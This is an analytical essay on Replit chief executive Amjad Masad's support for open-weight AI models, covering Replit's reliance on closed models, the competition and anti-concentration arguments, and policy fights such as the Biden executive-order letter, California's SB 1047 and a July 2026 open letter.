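# Amjad Masad's support for open-source and open-weight AI models

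## Who Amjad Masad is and what open-weight models are

Amjad Masad is a programmer and the chief executive of Replit, an American software company that he co-founded in 2016. Replit's main product is an AI agent that designs, writes, tests and hosts apps that customers describe in ordinary language. Since the early 2020s, Masad has argued publicly that powerful AI models should be available for anyone to download and build on. He believes that open models speed up competition and invention and keep a handful of companies from controlling the technology, and he is sceptical of people who say releasing them is dangerous. Replit itself, however, runs mostly on models that neither it nor its customers can download.

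### Weights, and what a copy of them allows

A language model predicts text. It splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes those lists through many layers of multiplication and addition. The last layer produces a probability for every token that might come next. The numbers the model multiplies by are its weights. They start out random, and training adjusts them slightly, again and again, over huge amounts of text, so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Later rounds of training change the weights further to turn this text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests. The weights store what the model has learned, such as French grammar or Python, so anyone who has the file of weights more or less has the model.

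At two bytes per weight, a common format, the file for a model with 3 billion weights takes up about 6 gigabytes and fits on a laptop. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes and needs a server with many specialised chips.

An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download its weights file. A programmer who downloads it can run the model on her own machines without sending any information about her use to the company that trained it. She can inspect the model by tracing which internal numbers rise and fall as it processes a sentence. She can fine-tune it, which means training it further on her own examples to change its skills or behaviour. She can also host it for her own customers or as a paid service for others, as far as the licence permits.

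A closed model stays on servers that its developer controls. A programmer sends it text over the internet and gets text back, at a price the developer sets. The developer can raise that price, retire the model or refuse her access. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, but they keep the altered weights too. Controlling the servers also lets a developer watch for misuse and cut off abusers, which nobody can do when people run a downloaded model on their own computers.

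The right to run a model also doesn't guarantee the ability to run it. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a survey of the field by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, reports that the best model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the leading model on a widely used index of capability, and the best that fits on one graphics chip scored twenty-three points below. Of some 1,400 developers who answered a question about obstacles to using open models, 27% named the cost of infrastructure or computing, 23% the complexity of deployment and hosting, and only 17% poor model performance. Open models reached production, meaning real use by customers or staff, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla blames on the tooling. Mozilla has championed open source for decades, so its figures on the difficulties are easier to trust than its enthusiasm.

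### Why open weights are not quite open source

Open-source software comes with its source code, the instructions that programmers write and read. Weights are more like the finished program that a computer runs. People can use and modify them, but cannot tell from them how the developer made them. To learn that, they would need the training code and a good description of the training data.

The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, tried to settle what the term means for AI with its Open Source AI Definition. Its *State of the Source at ATO 2025* dates that definition to October 2024 and says it was meant to end the confusion created by many models claiming to be "open" in different senses. In the strict sense, an open-source model comes with the code and the data information that someone would need to study and rebuild it. *The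 AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, also from the Initiative, grants that weights alone have immediate value, because they free developers from dependence on any one vendor, but holds that they do not give enough access to study and modify a system properly.

Hardly any well-known release meets the strict standard. Mozilla's analysts reviewed sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the data recipe the definition requires. The ten criteria printed beside that finding are the Open Source Initiative's older ones for software licences, which don't cover training data. The data requirement comes from the 2024 definition. Approved licences are more common. The Initiative counted them on half of the ten most heavily used models in Mozilla's report, but a licence doesn't reveal what a model was trained on. Full release is possible, though. Mozilla's chief technology officer,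 Raffi Krikorian, cites a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code.

Masad, like much of the press, often says "open source" when only the weights are public. This imprecision is harmless for some of his arguments, because a start-up that wants a cheaper supplier, or a model that no one can withdraw, needs the weights and a decent licence but not the training data. It matters more when someone praises open models for transparency. Outsiders can probe an open-weight model for bias or hidden behaviour far more thoroughly than a closed one, but they usually can't check what data it was trained on.

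### From an open-source sandbox to Replit

Masad grew up in Amman, Jordan, in a family with Palestinian roots, and as a teenager sold software for managing internet cafés. Replit began as a hobby project. According to Contrary Research, Masad was working at Yahoo and trying to learn four new programming languages a year, but he lacked a portable place to practise. With a classmate, Max Shawabkeh, he built one that ran in a web browser. They called it repl.it, after the "read-eval-print loop", a programmer's term for a prompt that takes a line of code, runs it and shows the result. They then released the project as open source.

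Platformer's *Replit’s CEO on building a company that can run itself*, a summer 2026 interview with the journalist Casey Newton, covers the rest of Masad's career. He moved to the United States to be a founding engineer at Codecademy, an online programming school, and later ran JavaScript infrastructure at Facebook. In 2016 he started Replit with his wife, the designer Haya Odeh. At first it was a site where beginners could run code without installing anything.

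Masad had given away working software years before anyone asked him about model weights, and this probably shaped his sympathies. But that experience only weakly supports the case for open-weight models, because a sandbox for practising Python raises few of critics' worries about powerful models.

Masad says he became interested in language models in 2019, when he saw OpenAI's GPT-2 and concluded that machines would soon translate plain language into code. OpenAI eventually published GPT-2's weights but kept its successor, GPT-3, closed. Replit became an early GPT-3 customer.

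### Whose models Replit sells

Replit raised $400 million in March 2026 at a valuation of $9 billion. The company says that more than 50 million people build on it and that it is on course to reach $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of the year. According to Platformer, its revenue for all of 2024 was $2.8 million.

Replit's product relies mainly on other companies' models. In April 2026, Replit moved the agent's Power mode, a setting for demanding work, to Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model from Anthropic (Replit, 2026). At the end of July, it began letting users choose the agent's main model (Replit, 2026). Replit's *Model selector* from that time lists seventeen models, counting faster variants separately. Seven are from Anthropic, four from OpenAI and two from Google, all closed. The other four are Kimi K3 and Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, DeepSeek V4 Flash from DeepSeek, and GLM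 5.2 from Z.ai, three Chinese developers known for publishing their models' weights.

The open-weight model Masad talks about is Kimi K3. Replit offers it for building apps and in Replit Design, its tool for visual mock-ups, and he told Newton that it now designs better than Claude. But Replit's *Explore with different models*, which lists Kimi K3 beside two Claude models and one from OpenAI, recommends Claude Fable 5 to customers.

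In August Replit moved closer to OpenAI. *Replit taps OpenAI's low-cost Luna model for new 'Free Mode'* (Forlini, 2026), in *Fortune*, reported that Replit had made a new Free Mode, powered by a single model, OpenAI's inexpensive GPT-5.6 Luna, the default for subscribers on its $20 and $100 monthly plans. Michele Catasta, Replit's president and head of AI, said an 80% price cut on Luna had made the offer possible. He promised more joint launches and said the two companies were working "more and more closely". In OpenAI's announcement, *Replit expands access to software creation with GPT‑5.6 Luna* (2026), Masad thanked the company for the price cuts. The announcement concerns Free Mode, with harder tasks passing to the larger GPT-5.6 Sol, and does not name OpenAI as Replit's preferred partner for the agent as a whole.

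Replit also kept adding Anthropic's models. In Releasebot's *Replit Release Notes* (2026), a running copy of the company's product announcements, the entries from September to mid-November list three new Claude models and four new GPT models for the agent's menu, but no new open-weight models.

A week after Free Mode, the company introduced automatic routing, in which software picks a model for each task and can switch as the task changes. Replit's *Intelligent Model Routing* (2026) claims the same output quality at 65% lower cost than the previous version of its most powerful mode, based on the company's own tests. Paying users can still pick a model by hand in the higher modes but, according to a later version of Replit's *Model selector*, not in Free Mode. A Replit subscriber who changes no settings therefore starts on a closed OpenAI model, and one who wants Kimi K3 has to look for it.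 The open models' share of Replit's total work is unknown, because the catalogue only lists options and the router makes most of the choices out of sight.

Replit clearly benefits, as a buyer, from having many model suppliers. Podcast Digest's *Replit CEO*, a machine-written digest of Masad's 2026 appearance on the investment podcast 20VC, reports him arguing that a company like his must rethink its choice of models every three to six months, and that being locked in costs more than switching. Open-weight models help such a company even when it seldom uses them, because they give it an alternative to its current suppliers. Masad's convictions match Replit's commercial interests, though that doesn't make him insincere.

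### The models Replit gave away

Replit itself briefly developed open models. In spring 2023 it released replit-code-v1-3b, a model of about 2.7 billion weights that completed code in twenty programming languages. Replit trained it on part of The Stack, a public collection of permissively licensed source code, and published the weights under a Creative Commons licence that allowed commercial use as long as adapted versions kept the same terms. That October it released a successor, replit-code-v1.5-3b, under the more permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The new model had about 3 billion weights and was trained on a trillion tokens, mainly code, according to PulseAugur's *Replit offers AI coding tools to all 23M developers, releases new LLM*, an automated summary of the company's blog. Because The Stack is public, outsiders could see roughly what these models were trained on, which isn't possible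 with most of today's famous open-weight releases.

The series appears to have ended there. According to a machine-written summary on TubeGraph of an interview with the venture firm Redpoint, Replit built in-house so it could tailor the model to its needs, develop its own talent and depend less on outsiders. Even then it bought commercial models for general chat. Masad said in the same interview that a year earlier he might have bet on fine-tuning open models, but that the commercial side had since pulled ahead. He was blunter on 20VC, saying that Replit's 2023 models had beaten OpenAI's GPT-3.5 at coding (the digest gives no test or score), but that Anthropic was spending so much on agents that competing "would have been a dumb fight to pick".

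He now thinks companies like Replit have an opportunity to train their own models again, because progress in coding models has in his view levelled off, good open models exist to start from, and these companies have their own data. In the Platformer interview he described training a small model that estimates what a customer's request will cost, but he did not mention publishing it. The 2023 models are therefore evidence only that Replit released weights in the past, and Masad dropped that effort when closed developers outspent him.

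### Interviews, signatures and company statements

Masad's views on openness are recorded in things he said, texts he signed and positions his company took, which do not carry equal weight. A long interview is the best guide to his reasoning because he chooses the words and the interviewer can push back, though a chief executive also uses interviews to promote his product. Newton's interview was edited for length. The podcast digests are even less exact, and can be relied on for the general meaning of a remark but hardly at all for its wording.

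When Masad signs an open letter, he publicly commits himself to its main demand. But other people usually drafted the letter, and signatories routinely tolerate sentences they would not have written. His signature also doesn't show which of the letter's arguments persuaded him.

A company's signature on a document such as the July 2026 open letter on open weights is weaker evidence of Masad's own views. It shows that the company was willing to be associated with the position, which may reflect its leader's beliefs, its commercial interest or both. Statements by Replit's other executives call for the same caution. When Catasta told *Fortune* that many tasks do not need a frontier model, he was explaining why Replit had chosen a cheap closed one, and his remark is not evidence of whether Masad thinks that model's weights should be public.

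## The case from competition and innovation

Masad's economic argument for open weights starts from the point that a small firm can download a model and build a product on it without asking the developer. Other companies can download the same model and sell access to it, so they have to compete on price. Developers of closed models then have to keep their own prices close to those of this cheap alternative, so even customers who never use an open model should pay less.

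### Building without asking

Replit's first AI product is a good example of building without permission. In *Replit* (2022), a December interview with Contrary Research, Masad described how the company made Ghostwriter, an assistant that completed code as people typed. It had to be cheap, and fast enough for people programming on phones with poor connections. His engineers found CodeGen, a research model from the software company Salesforce, which took more than ten seconds to finish a completion. They rewrote the software in C++, trained the model further and cut the median wait for the first line to 350 milliseconds. Eight weeks after finding CodeGen, Replit was selling Ghostwriter, and three graphics chips were serving about 5,000 weekly users.

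Replit couldn't have done this with OpenAI's closed GPT-3. When an audience member asked why he hadn't relied on GPT, Masad admitted that Replit had a "disease" of wanting to build things itself, but also cited speed, cheap computing and "total control". Replit still sent slower jobs to OpenAI.

He also thought that start-ups could train small, specialised models but that the big companies had "somewhat of a monopoly on really big models". He didn't expect an up-and-coming company to produce an open alternative to GPT-4, and that forecast held for about two years. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, which compares benchmark scores, lists 94.1 for DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, and 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

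Start-ups can now begin from much stronger models than CodeGen. Cursor, whose coding tool competes with Replit, built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The investor Tunguz thinks Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 because it was eight weeks old, while OpenAI's open-weight model was eight months old.

### Many sellers, one model

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and within three days had to stop taking new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity. New customers would have had to wait if the model were closed, but Moonshot had promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that this allows other companies to serve the model on their own machines while Moonshot continues to sell access itself. A customer can move between hosts without adapting its product to a new model, which makes it hard for any host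 to charge much more than the model costs to run. Few companies can host K3, though, because its 2.8 trillion weights fill about 5.6 terabytes, so a start-up mostly gains from this competition as a customer.

According to Podcast Digest, Masad said on 20VC that an oligopoly of AI companies would "naturally collude on price", and suggested that the US government start a consortium for open models to keep the market competitive. Catasta, Replit's president, made a more modest point when a reporter asked him about a proposed US ban on Chinese models. Forlini (2026) reports in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that he said those models could "apply some price pressure", which everyone in the business would welcome.

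OpenAI's price cut on Luna, the model behind Replit's Free Mode, looks like what Catasta hoped for. It came on 30 July, three days after Moonshot's deadline for the K3 weights, and Forlini described it in the context of competition from cheap Chinese models. Thibault Sottiaux, OpenAI's head of core products, said the model had become more efficient to run. Both explanations can be true, since efficiency made the cut affordable, but a company with no rivals could have kept the savings. The rivals need not have been open models, though. In May, Masad told TechCrunch that Google's closed Flash model was beating open models at cheap, fast work.

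The pressure is harder to see at the top of the market. An undated article in The Information reports that the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI had barely fallen in price in a year, which reduced the margins of companies like Replit. Data from Vercel, a web-hosting company whose gateway gives developers access to many models, are mixed. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that open-weight models handled 56% of the gateway's tokens in August 2026 and that the average price per token fell by 23.2%. But that average falls whenever developers move work to cheaper models, even if nobody cuts a price. *Why the rise of open source AI isn’t hurting Anthropic … yet*, a machine-written summary from AInauten in July, reports that Anthropic still received more than half of the money spent through the gateway. Developers are clearly saving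 money by switching, but there is less evidence that this has forced companies with closed models to charge less.

### Ten million tokens at two prices

Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 has a list price of $4.40 per million output tokens, 91% less than Claude Fable 5's $50. These prices come from 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on an autumn survey by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

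Models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. If GLM used three times as many as Claude, it would cost $132, and it would have to use more than eleven times as many before Claude became cheaper. The calculation also leaves out input tokens, which matter a lot when an agent has to read a large body of existing code.

Quality could matter more than either. If a programmer who costs $100 an hour had to fix GLM's work, about four and a half hours of fixes would cancel out the saving. In one test, however, GLM beat Fable 5 at designing web pages from a single prompt. Udinmwen (2026), in *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns*, attributes the win to reliable, template-like layouts, a strength that may not carry over to long or unusual jobs.

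Choosing these two models to compare also favors the open side. In its September edition, Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the closed leader on a general index of capability, at 60% of the price. A 40% discount is still worth having, but a company might well give it up for better work, and Masad probably would. On 20VC he called cost secondary to performance and warned that companies that save money at the expense of performance will lose. He thinks cost becomes the main question once models stop improving much, so his price argument is strongest for jobs that cheap models already do well.

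### Llama, and what happens when the giver stops

Masad's best-documented support for a particular open model is for Llama, a family that Meta began releasing in February 2023. When Llama 2 came out that July, Meta published a three-sentence statement of support signed by dozens of executives, investors and academics, including Masad. The signatories backed "an open innovation approach to AI", which they said gives everyone a stake in developing the technology and brings "visibility, scrutiny and trust". They added that opening "today's Llama models" would let everyone benefit. They did not mention prices. Because they referred only to "today's" models, Masad's signature doesn't commit him to supporting the release of every future model, however powerful.

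Masad was more forthcoming that September on the podcast No Priors. *Meta made its Llama 2 AI model open-source because 'Zuck has balls'* (Barr, 2023) quotes him as saying it took "a certain amount of guts" to release such a model while politicians were attacking Meta for it. He compared Llama with Facebook's Open Compute project, which published designs for data-centre hardware so that anyone could use and improve them, and recalled asking Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, why he hadn't done the same for language models. Masad was surprised that no other large technology company had followed, and he feared that none would take over if Meta stopped. He thought worries about AI safety made open releases "a little toxic" for companies with reputations to protect.

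Masad was praising mostly potential, since Llama 2 scored 39.9 on SemiAnalysis's composite, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. He also did not praise everything Meta released. In the Redpoint interview that TubeGraph summarises, he doubted whether Code Llama, a version for programming, was as good as its benchmark scores suggested. When Llama 3.1 appeared in July 2024, Business Insider's *Everybody seems to love Zuck right now* (2024) collected praise from Elon Musk and the heads of Shopify and Perplexity, but nothing from Masad.

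His fear about Meta partly came true. Meta turned towards closed development in 2025, and its next family of models, Muse, was proprietary at first. But *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 10 August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a group of open-weight models small enough for a laptop, and promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model at the time. Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay the same day arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) was less reverent. Meta seems to favour openness most when it is behind its competitors, and Nolan notes that its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

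A start-up that had built on Llama still had its copy, because Meta can't recall a download. But it could no longer count on Meta to provide a better model, and relying on an ageing one is a disadvantage when competitors upgrade every few months.

But Masad was too pessimistic about successors to Meta. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai took its place, and OpenAI and Google now publish some weights while keeping their best models closed. The competition argument therefore doesn't depend on any one generous company, as long as several have their own reasons to give models away, but those reasons can change. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that a shortage of advanced chips makes open release more attractive to Chinese developers. If Moonshot could serve all its customers itself, it would have less reason to share its models.

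### Kimi K3 and the three-month lag

By August 2026, Masad's praise had moved to Kimi. He called Kimi K3 "a better designer than Claude" because, he told Platformer, Claude "jumps straight to code" while Kimi reasons about a design first, as it does with software engineering. Catasta had said in July that Kimi was "pretty exceptional" at design in Replit's early tests. Neither man gave a score, and Masad was explaining why customers should choose Replit over Claude Design, Anthropic's competing product. It is still notable that he ranked a model anyone can download above Claude for design, given how much Replit relies on Anthropic.

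Closed models remain ahead across tasks in general. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open-weight model's lag by counting back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a common index.

| Open-weight model | Weights released | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
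| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the leading models. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. These gaps grow by a day every day until a better open model appears. Other estimates are close. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. All these figures compare public models, and the leading laboratories may reach the same scores earlier with models they haven't released.

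The table shows no steady narrowing of the gap, but the price argument doesn't depend on one. A customer who can wait about three months gets roughly the performance that used to be the best, usually for less. The claim about innovation is harder to defend, because many new products need the best model available now. Jesse Zhang, who runs the AI company Decagon, says that established uses are moving to smaller open models while new ones still start on top closed models. Replit's own history fits this pattern. Masad told Platformer that the Claude models of 2025 convinced him that people no longer needed to code, and his company has since grown on that idea.

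### Replit's interest, and who pays for the research

Forlini was unimpressed by the industry's defence of Chinese open models in July. She wrote that everyone speaking up had a business interest, including Replit, because open models give it more control and can cost it less. She is plainly right, but a business interest is a reason to check the argument rather than dismiss it. The prices and lags above come from people outside Replit. Cheap models also help Replit's competitors, as Cursor's use of Kimi shows, and Replit's customers gain whenever it passes savings on.

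Replit's commercial interest matters mainly because it gives the company no reason to count some of the downsides of open weights. Replit doesn't have to earn back the cost of training a frontier model, and strangers would bear most of the harm if someone misused an open model. The company is therefore a good source on whether open weights help people who build apps, but a poor source on whether they are good for everyone else.

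A more serious objection concerns the cost of training. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", which he called "a dystopian hellscape". Ball's employer sells closed models, so he has an interest too, but a related economic worry is sound. A developer spends heavily on training before it sells anything, then recovers the money by charging more than the model costs to run. If a free model of similar quality is released three months later and a dozen hosts sell it at little more than running cost, the developer has about three months to earn its money back. Investors who doubt that it can will fund less research, and open developers will have less to catch up with. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) likewise treats the future of open models as a question of economics more than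 ability.

Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel's gateway suggests that this hasn't happened yet. Open developers can also earn money by selling access to their own models. But some open models are cheap to make partly because someone else paid for the expensive part. Meta trained Muse Glimmer by distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, here the proprietary Muse Spark. Meta owns both, so nobody lost out. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. Those that do are benefiting from research they didn't fund.

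Masad has seen the benefits of such spending at Replit, which dropped its own models and built its business largely on Anthropic's. His argument depends on someone continuing to make that investment. For now, customers pay well for a lead of about three months, but a lead of two weeks would be much harder to sell.

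## The case against control by a few companies

A company with the leading model can charge a high price for it, turn customers away, forbid certain kinds of product and decide which questions the model will answer. Masad argues on political grounds that a few companies should not hold that power over such a general technology, and that safety rules could make it permanent by burdening everyone who tries to catch up. Open weights weaken that power because a developer can't take back a model that thousands of people have copied.

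### Hype, Microsoft and the "priesthood"

At the end of March 2023, Masad appeared at a conference with Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face. Microsoft had put another $10 billion into OpenAI that January, and OpenAI had just released GPT-4 without disclosing how it built the model. The journalist Eric Newcomer hosted the conversation and released it as a podcast, *Cerebral Valley* (2023). In his summary, Newcomer listed the threat from OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft as the first topic.

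*The Openness of AI* (Harrison, Mulyar and colleagues, 2023) quotes parts of the exchange. Delangue called concentration of power "the main risk for AI today", and Masad said that fear serves the companies that already have the power. He said Microsoft researchers with early access to GPT-4 had written a paper calling it "first contact with artificial general intelligence", then toned this down to "sparks of AGI". In his view, the big companies were using research as marketing and profiting from the anxiety it caused.

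That gives companies a motive to exaggerate, but the danger may still be real. Masad could have found better evidence in OpenAI's own explanation for keeping GPT-4 closed. Harrison and colleagues also quote Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, as saying that competition was a more pressing reason than safety, though he expected that to change.

The worry about what models will say comes from how developers train them. People rate a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to produce more of what they liked, so the preferences of the raters and of whoever instructs them shape the answers every user gets. Martin Laprise, an AI scientist whom Harrison and colleagues quote, found it disturbing that people might hand part of their thinking to a model shaped by "a really small group of curators". Open-weight models also have curators, but other people can retrain them.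 In February 2025, for example, the AI search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 to discuss subjects that China censors, and published the altered weights.

Masad returned to the theme in an interview with Freethink. He called Silicon Valley a "priesthood" that controls how people use and create software, and compared it to the small literate class before the printing press. He said that it should not be deciding "what is true and what is not true". The interview is undated but probably appeared in the second half of 2024, because the article describes "Little Tech" as a new phrase of the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who published an essay on it that July.

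His remedy in that passage was computer literacy rather than open weights. He argued that people who understand code will at least notice when algorithms manipulate them, and can move their own data from one app to another. Replit sells something close to this. But a customer who describes an app in English and has a closed model write it no longer needs the programmers and now depends on the even smaller group that controls the model.

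### Regulating uses instead of models

Masad told Freethink that governments shouldn't regulate foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products build on. He said governments should be clear about what happens when someone applies those models to "critical human civilizational components". He doesn't oppose all regulation, and said founders would rather have clear copyright rules than no rules and a stream of lawsuits.

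Masad wanted international law to limit AI weapons, and cited a report in +972 Magazine on Israel's use of AI to help choose bombing targets in Gaza. He also wanted AI kept out of power plants, water systems and above all nuclear plants, because a model that is right 99% of the time could still cause a catastrophe the other 1%. He might allow neural networks there if engineers combined them with something more deterministic, such as an ordinary program that blocks commands outside fixed limits.

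All of this works well for accidents. Regulators can find a power company and revoke its licence, so an inspector can ask which model it uses and what happens when the model is wrong. Someone who downloads a model to attack the power company will not ask for permission. The police can arrest him afterwards, if they find him, but the developer can't see what he is doing or cut him off. A developer or regulator can reliably withhold an open-weight model only before its release. A rule that applies at that stage is a rule about foundation models, and Masad rejects such rules.

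Masad could answer that checks before release would burden every harmless user because of a few criminals, who may have other tools anyway. That reply is fair if the download adds little to what those criminals could already do. But his rule then depends on a factual claim about misuse, and in the interview he mostly dismissed the most extreme fears. He called the idea that AI could kill everyone "dumb" and thought some of the people spreading it wanted "regulatory capture and overregulation so that they can win". Regulatory capture happens when regulation ends up serving the established companies it was meant to restrain.

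### The letter to President Biden

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that told the government to develop guidelines for testing AI models and required developers of the most powerful ones to report to it. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in Replit, sent Biden a letter objecting to the order within days. A November 2023 story in the Press Herald names Masad among the signatories, along with the heads of Shopify and the French AI company Mistral.

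Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, said the reporting duty would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop, and that the order could hurt open-source developers. Compliance is largely a fixed cost, which is the basis of his side's complaint. If satisfying a regulator costs $2 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue can easily absorb the expense, but a start-up with $2 million in the bank will close, even if the rule's writers were sincere.

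There was also some evidence of self-interest. OpenAI had told the government that it favoured registering and licensing "highly capable" models, according to Harrison and colleagues, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had backed licensing by an independent body. Horowitz told Axios (2024) that parts of the order, including its approach to open-source software, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture". However, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said publicly that regulation should fall on established companies with powerful models and not damage competition.

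The order did not require Replit to report its models, which were far below the reporting threshold. For general-purpose models, that threshold was 10²⁶ training operations. Replit's model released that October had 3 billion weights and was trained on a trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb, six operations per weight per token, puts its training at about 1.8 × 10²² operations. Replit would have had to use more than 5,000 times as much computation to reach the threshold. Masad could still worry that the threshold would fall, or that the rules would discourage Meta from giving away models that start-ups used.

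The letter also contained a false claim. Safety advocates often describe AI models as black boxes because nobody can follow the reasoning behind their outputs. The signatories told Biden that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue" and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models. Neel Nanda, who leads work on the problem at Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known this was untrue, according to If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page by prominent critics of the industry. Casado later admitted that the claim was false, as did the programmer John Carmack, who had signed the letter and said he "hadn't proofread" it.

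Published weights do help researchers look inside a model. According to the same page, the research lab Transluce examined a small version of Llama 3.1 that wrongly gave 9.11 as larger than 9.9. The researchers found that the question activated parts of the model associated with the September 11 attacks, and with calendar dates and Bible verses, where 9.11 comes after 9.9. When they suppressed the parts for dates and verses, the model answered correctly. The work was impressive, but it explained only one arithmetic mistake in a small model, and it came a year after the letter had declared the whole problem solved.

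Masad does not seem to have commented on the claim, and he may have read the letter no more closely than Carmack did. But he signed it, and it gave a president false reassurance about safety. According to If Anyone Builds It, no signatory is known to have asked the government to correct it.

### California's SB 1047

California came closer to putting legal duties on open-weight developers. In 2024 state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to Fortune (2024), developers would mainly have to write safety protocols, protect their models from hackers, report security incidents and be able to shut a model down, and they could be liable if a model ran out of control.

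The shutdown duty alarmed supporters of open weights because a developer cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computer. A group of start-ups called it a possible "de facto ban on open-source AI development", according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. But Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* points out that the bill included explicit exemptions for open-source technology from the provision critics said would devastate it. The final text required a developer to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled.

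Liability was a more serious problem. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reports that the AI Alliance, a group that includes Meta and IBM, objected that developers have little or no control over a model once someone else has downloaded it. If a criminal retrained the model to remove its safeguards, the original developer might have to show that it had taken reasonable care to prevent this. A cautious company would then not release its best weights. In a letter that the R Street Institute published, a coalition conceded that the bill banned no existing open model, but predicted "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today’s frontier". I find this the most convincing of the objections, though it is a prediction about how lawyers would advise their clients.

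Wiener did change the bill. An early version would have made developers certify their models' safety to a new state office under penalty of perjury, according to *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a critique by the industry group Chamber of Progress. Fortune reported that amendments in August 2024 dropped the plan for a new regulator. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its harms. In a reply reproduced by Longterm Wiki, Wiener told the remaining critics that the bill only held the big laboratories to their existing promise to check their largest models for catastrophic dangers. He added that companies couldn't avoid it by leaving California, because it applied to every company doing business there.

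Most of the companies that should have welcomed regulatory capture fought the bill, even though several opponents said capture was what it amounted to. The Markup (2024) reported that Meta, Microsoft and Google sent lawmakers long letters of objection. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported that OpenAI wrote to Wiener saying it wanted federal rules instead. Meta had open models to protect, but the other three made their money mainly from closed ones and still objected. They may have hoped for federal rules that they could shape more easily, but that is a different accusation from the one the bill's opponents made.

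Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system "is deployed in high-risk environments", a criterion very close to Masad's rule. He also warned that smaller models might prove just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, which would favour regulating more models.

Masad appears to have made no public statement on the bill, although he may have posted about it on X. He is not among the 228 signatories of *Open Letter*, a petition asking Newsom to veto the bill. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor, opposed the bill, but that is not evidence of Masad's position.

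### Fable 5 and the letter of July 2026

In June 2026, the Trump administration's new AI policies forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 shortly after its release, though the model later returned. Palazzolo reports in *Why Open-Source Models Are Benefitting From The White House Clampdown* that developers who had built apps on the model felt burned, and that many grew more interested in open models. The government has trouble keeping open models from companies that don't do business with it.

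A company running an open-weight model on its own servers would not have been affected. The episode is the best recent evidence for Masad's argument, although he had warned about powerful companies, and here a government used one company's control of a model to cut off everyone who relied on it. People who worry about misuse will see the episode differently, because they want someone to be able to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous, and nobody can withdraw Kimi K3.

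By July, Washington was considering a ban on Chinese models. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) describes the open letter that followed as a Microsoft project meant to counter any desire within the government to restrict open weights over safety. He thinks the treatment of Fable 5 made concern about such restrictions reasonable. The original version of the letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is dated 24 July and has 25 signatories, including Replit. Masad's name does not appear because only organisations signed.

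The signatories argue that relying on a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure", and ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They don't mention China. They also make claims about security that Dario Amodei and others dispute.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) did not list OpenAI, Google or Anthropic on the first day, as The State of AI pointed out. By 3 August, it listed more than 270 organisations, including OpenAI and Google. Anthropic never joined and instead published its own position, in which Amodei said the company had never advocated a ban on open weights.

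Microsoft organised a protest against concentrated power, which is a little odd given that Masad and Delangue had discussed its partnership with OpenAI as a threat three years earlier. Microsoft rents out computers and NVIDIA sells the chips inside them, so both can earn money whichever model a customer runs. Their support shows that open weights suit some very large companies, but it is weak evidence that open weights would reduce the power of large companies in general.

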